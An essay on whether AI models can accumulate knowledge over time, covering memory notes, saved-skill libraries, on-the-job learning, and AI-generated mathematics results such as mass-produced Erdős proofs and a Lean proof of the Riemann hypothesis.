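Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that what a chatbot seems to remember about a user comes from a separate database, not from its weights. If an agent learns a fact about one supplier, Brandt, in a conversation on Monday, retraining won't build that fact into the model by Friday. The agent's developer may never see the conversation, and has little reason to teach the fact to every copy of the model. The next model might be better at spotting ambiguous dates in general, but it would still depend on the old notes for the fact about Brandt.

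*Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how long an agent could keep what it learns in notes while waiting for a new model. If each task needs half of a million-token context window, 500,000 tokens remain for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each would fill that space in 50 days. By then, a new model might be available to inherit the memories and compress them. These figures are made up, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes them as pessimistic. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

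A human clerk who made the same mistake would probably remember Brandt, and might also start checking whether its invoices use commas as decimal points. A note contains only what its writer thought to include. A capable model could infer the same thing about commas from the note, but would have to do so again in every new session.

### Libraries of saved skills

In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played the computer game Minecraft by writing programs. When a program worked, the software saved it with a description and retrieved it later if a new task seemed similar. New programs could call old ones, so Voyager could in principle keep building more complex programs from simpler ones. Without this library, it tended to stop making progress in the later stages of the game. However, people have written a great deal about Minecraft, so GPT-4 probably knew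 some of what it needed, such as what a pickaxe is for, before it started playing.

Researchers soon built similar libraries for mathematics. LEGO-Prover saves lemmas, which are small proven statements that can serve as steps in larger proofs, and TroVE saves Python functions. Reported accuracy rose with both systems, but *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) found that the systems hardly ever used what they had saved. The paper's experiments, which removed parts of the systems, suggested that most of the improvement came from self-correction, in which a model tries to fix its own mistakes, and self-consistency, in which it answers several times and the software takes the most common answer.

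Six months later, the same researchers returned to LEGO-Prover in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025). They found no evidence that it directly reused any lemma it had learned, and they found evidence against "soft" reuse, in which a model adapts a saved lemma to a new problem. They now recommend that tests of such systems give competing systems the same amount of computation, because building a library takes extra runs of the model, which can raise the score without any learning. For example, a model with a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem has a 51 per cent chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts.

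These findings cover only two systems, both built on models that are now old. Still, a growing library isn't evidence of growing knowledge unless someone counts how often the system uses it. More recent tests of stored text have had mixed results. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI's software managed its record of earlier play, but the improved instructions that GEPA wrote for finance didn't transfer to biology. Remembering how earlier levels worked helps a player in ARC-AGI-3's games, whereas biology didn't require anything the model had learned about finance.

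### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks models can't yet take over whole jobs in large part because they lack a good way to learn at work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel objects that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training programme around the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. People are valuable because they pick up such things from a few remarks and their own experience. He estimates that a job requires a hundred such judgements a day, and that they keep changing.

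As in his argument about evolution, Patel takes AI companies' spending on training particular skills as a sign that models still learn poorly. But a company selling a model this year might pay for that training even if it expected to have a model that learns much better in two years. His stronger point is that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one employer, which no developer can build into a model beforehand.

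Patel thought progress would be gradual, as it has been with learning from prompts since GPT-3. He expected a company to release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning, but thought models might take another five to ten years to learn as well as people do.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the opposite view, much like Shah's earlier case for external memory. It argues that people have to store new information in their synapses because their working memory is tiny, and that a model whose context window never filled up wouldn't need to do the equivalent. In its account, notes can supply the information a job requires, while each new model brings more intelligence. In *Teaching AI to learn*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly predicts that larger versions of existing systems will become indistinguishable from human learners. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also proposes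 training models to write better notes by rewarding them when later copies do well with those notes, which its author had not tried.

This reply works well for Brandt's invoices but less well for Byrnes's student of linear algebra. She gains concepts, which are neither facts nor higher intelligence, and the essay doesn't explain where a model would keep them between releases. The macrophages may be a similar case. A note could describe how they look on this laboratory's slides, and the context window could hold some labelled pictures, but recognising them reliably might take more practice than a prompt can provide.

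A reader of Patel's essay suggested considering all the copies of a model together. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job. If 20,000 copies do the work and a developer trains the next version on everything they record, each copy needs only a twentieth of the experience the person would need. The group would learn faster than the person, even though each copy learned more slowly. The reader admitted that this works only for jobs that many copies can do at once, and gave winning a war as an exception. The computer scientist Bing Liu told the publication Transformer that a system that learned like a person would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve. People currently do much of this work.

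Retraining could therefore let concepts accumulate slowly across models, even if no single model accumulates them. One model might publish a new idea, and its successor might learn it in pretraining and build on it. Pope describes human culture similarly, with each generation starting from what earlier ones wrote down. The learner would then be the whole series of models and the people who choose their training data. This may already be possible in mathematics, where models now produce papers that other models can read.

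### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics is a demanding test of accumulating knowledge because its concepts depend on each other in long chains. OpenAI's models had an unimpressive record a year before they began producing results in bulk. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions that other people had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. By February 2026, AI tools had helped with about 100 of Erdős's problems and had constructed an original proof in at least two cases, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026).

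That May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a paper explaining it. Then on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, again from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9 per cent. OpenAI claimed to have completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at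 $100 to $1,000.

About 42 per cent of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can't confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, so someone still has to compare the two. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones.

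Those three papers show how results can build on each other and how one mistake can spread. Other papers in the release also build on one another. One is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide, for every equation made of whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof that no algorithm can do this depends on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either one when Leech and colleagues wrote. Four other papers in the release cite a result about the Riemann zeta function.

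These chains come closer than the skill libraries did to building new knowledge on other new knowledge, but the model was building on theorems. A mathematician can use a theorem without understanding its proof, much as the agent could run a saved program for reading dates. It is also unclear how earlier results became available to the model when it worked on later ones. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but it released the prompts for only ten results. If someone pasted the two earlier theorems into the prompt for the Hilbert problem, then a person, rather than the system, carried those results forward.

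### New proofs and new concepts

The result on the zeta function drew the most attention. The places where this function equals zero determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood cases, each zero has a "real part" between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that it is always exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8 and, by symmetry, never below 1/8. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. The Lean version states the theorem in nine lines using a standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistranslation.

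The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. It also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers with some property are left after others have been removed. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said that it used many things people had toyed with but hadn't put together. This seems to be recombination, like Byrnes's banana hat, on a much larger scale. That is no reason to dismiss it, since human mathematicians also make discoveries by combining known methods, and Byrnes never claimed that recombination was easy.

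On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They released 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on the code and confirmed the result the next day, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. There is no readable version of the proof, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the code, said "we just don't know what the proof is". Claude's explanation was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

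In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize such problems because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Tao was describing an expectation, and Claude's proof may instead show that existing mathematics can solve more than anyone thought. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's result. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from known techniques.

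Mathematicians care about the difference because they want concepts that explain why a statement is true and help with other problems. Negative numbers, for example, made sense of subtracting three from two and have since found many other uses. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested models on ten questions from their own unpublished research. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, reports their argument that most of the important work in modern research is finding out what the question is and developing a framework for answering it. OpenAI and Alpöge, by contrast, started with questions that other people had already asked.

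One way to look for new concepts is to examine the Lean code. A proof in Lean has to define every object it uses, so researchers could list the definitions that appear nowhere in earlier mathematics and count how many separate arguments depend on each. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues asked much the same question about LEGO-Prover's lemmas. Most of the definitions would probably be trivial. Alpöge himself said the code was "full of garbage", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. But a definition that a model introduced for one purpose and then used in ten unrelated arguments would be a good candidate for a new concept.

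Lean also provides an unusually reliable memory. Software checks each lemma, which then stays available with the same meaning. This store is growing quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Another company, Axiom Math, translated a classification of mathematical structures that fills tens of thousands of pages and that no person had fully understood. These translations of existing mathematics added no new concepts, but later systems can build on them without checking them again. Few other fields have a comparable store, and an agent paying invoices has none.

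### Who supplied the ideas

Outsiders can't tell whether an idea is new to a model without knowing what it was trained on, and the companies don't publish their training data. This has already caused a serious dispute. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the flow of liquids and gases. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can search the training text for those ideas, as researchers who train a model like talkie can.

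People also choose the problems and decide which answers to publish. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge picked the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". The result is still impressive, but it doesn't show that Claude could have found the approach alone. Similarly, OpenAI's release includes only the 372 problems whose results the company thought were worth publishing. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work.

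Large totals can be misleading too. Left to Solve, a website that a French student launched on 26 November, lets anyone set an AI agent to work on open problems. Within days it reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide explains in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some agents had correctly proved a miscopied statement.

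The best evidence of a new concept would be later work that depends on it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that its disproof of Erdős's conjecture had inspired further research by August, and Leech and colleagues mention a follow-up to the zeta result. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. That would make the ideas valuable, but in his account the mathematicians do the learning.

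A model would have to keep the ideas and build on them itself to meet the definition of cumulative concept learning. Nothing Claude worked out with Alpöge changed its weights during their conversations. Unless Anthropic trains a later model on that work, Claude has to start each new session with whatever it can get from 17 million lines of code, or from the quarter of a million pages that Alpöge decided not to publish.
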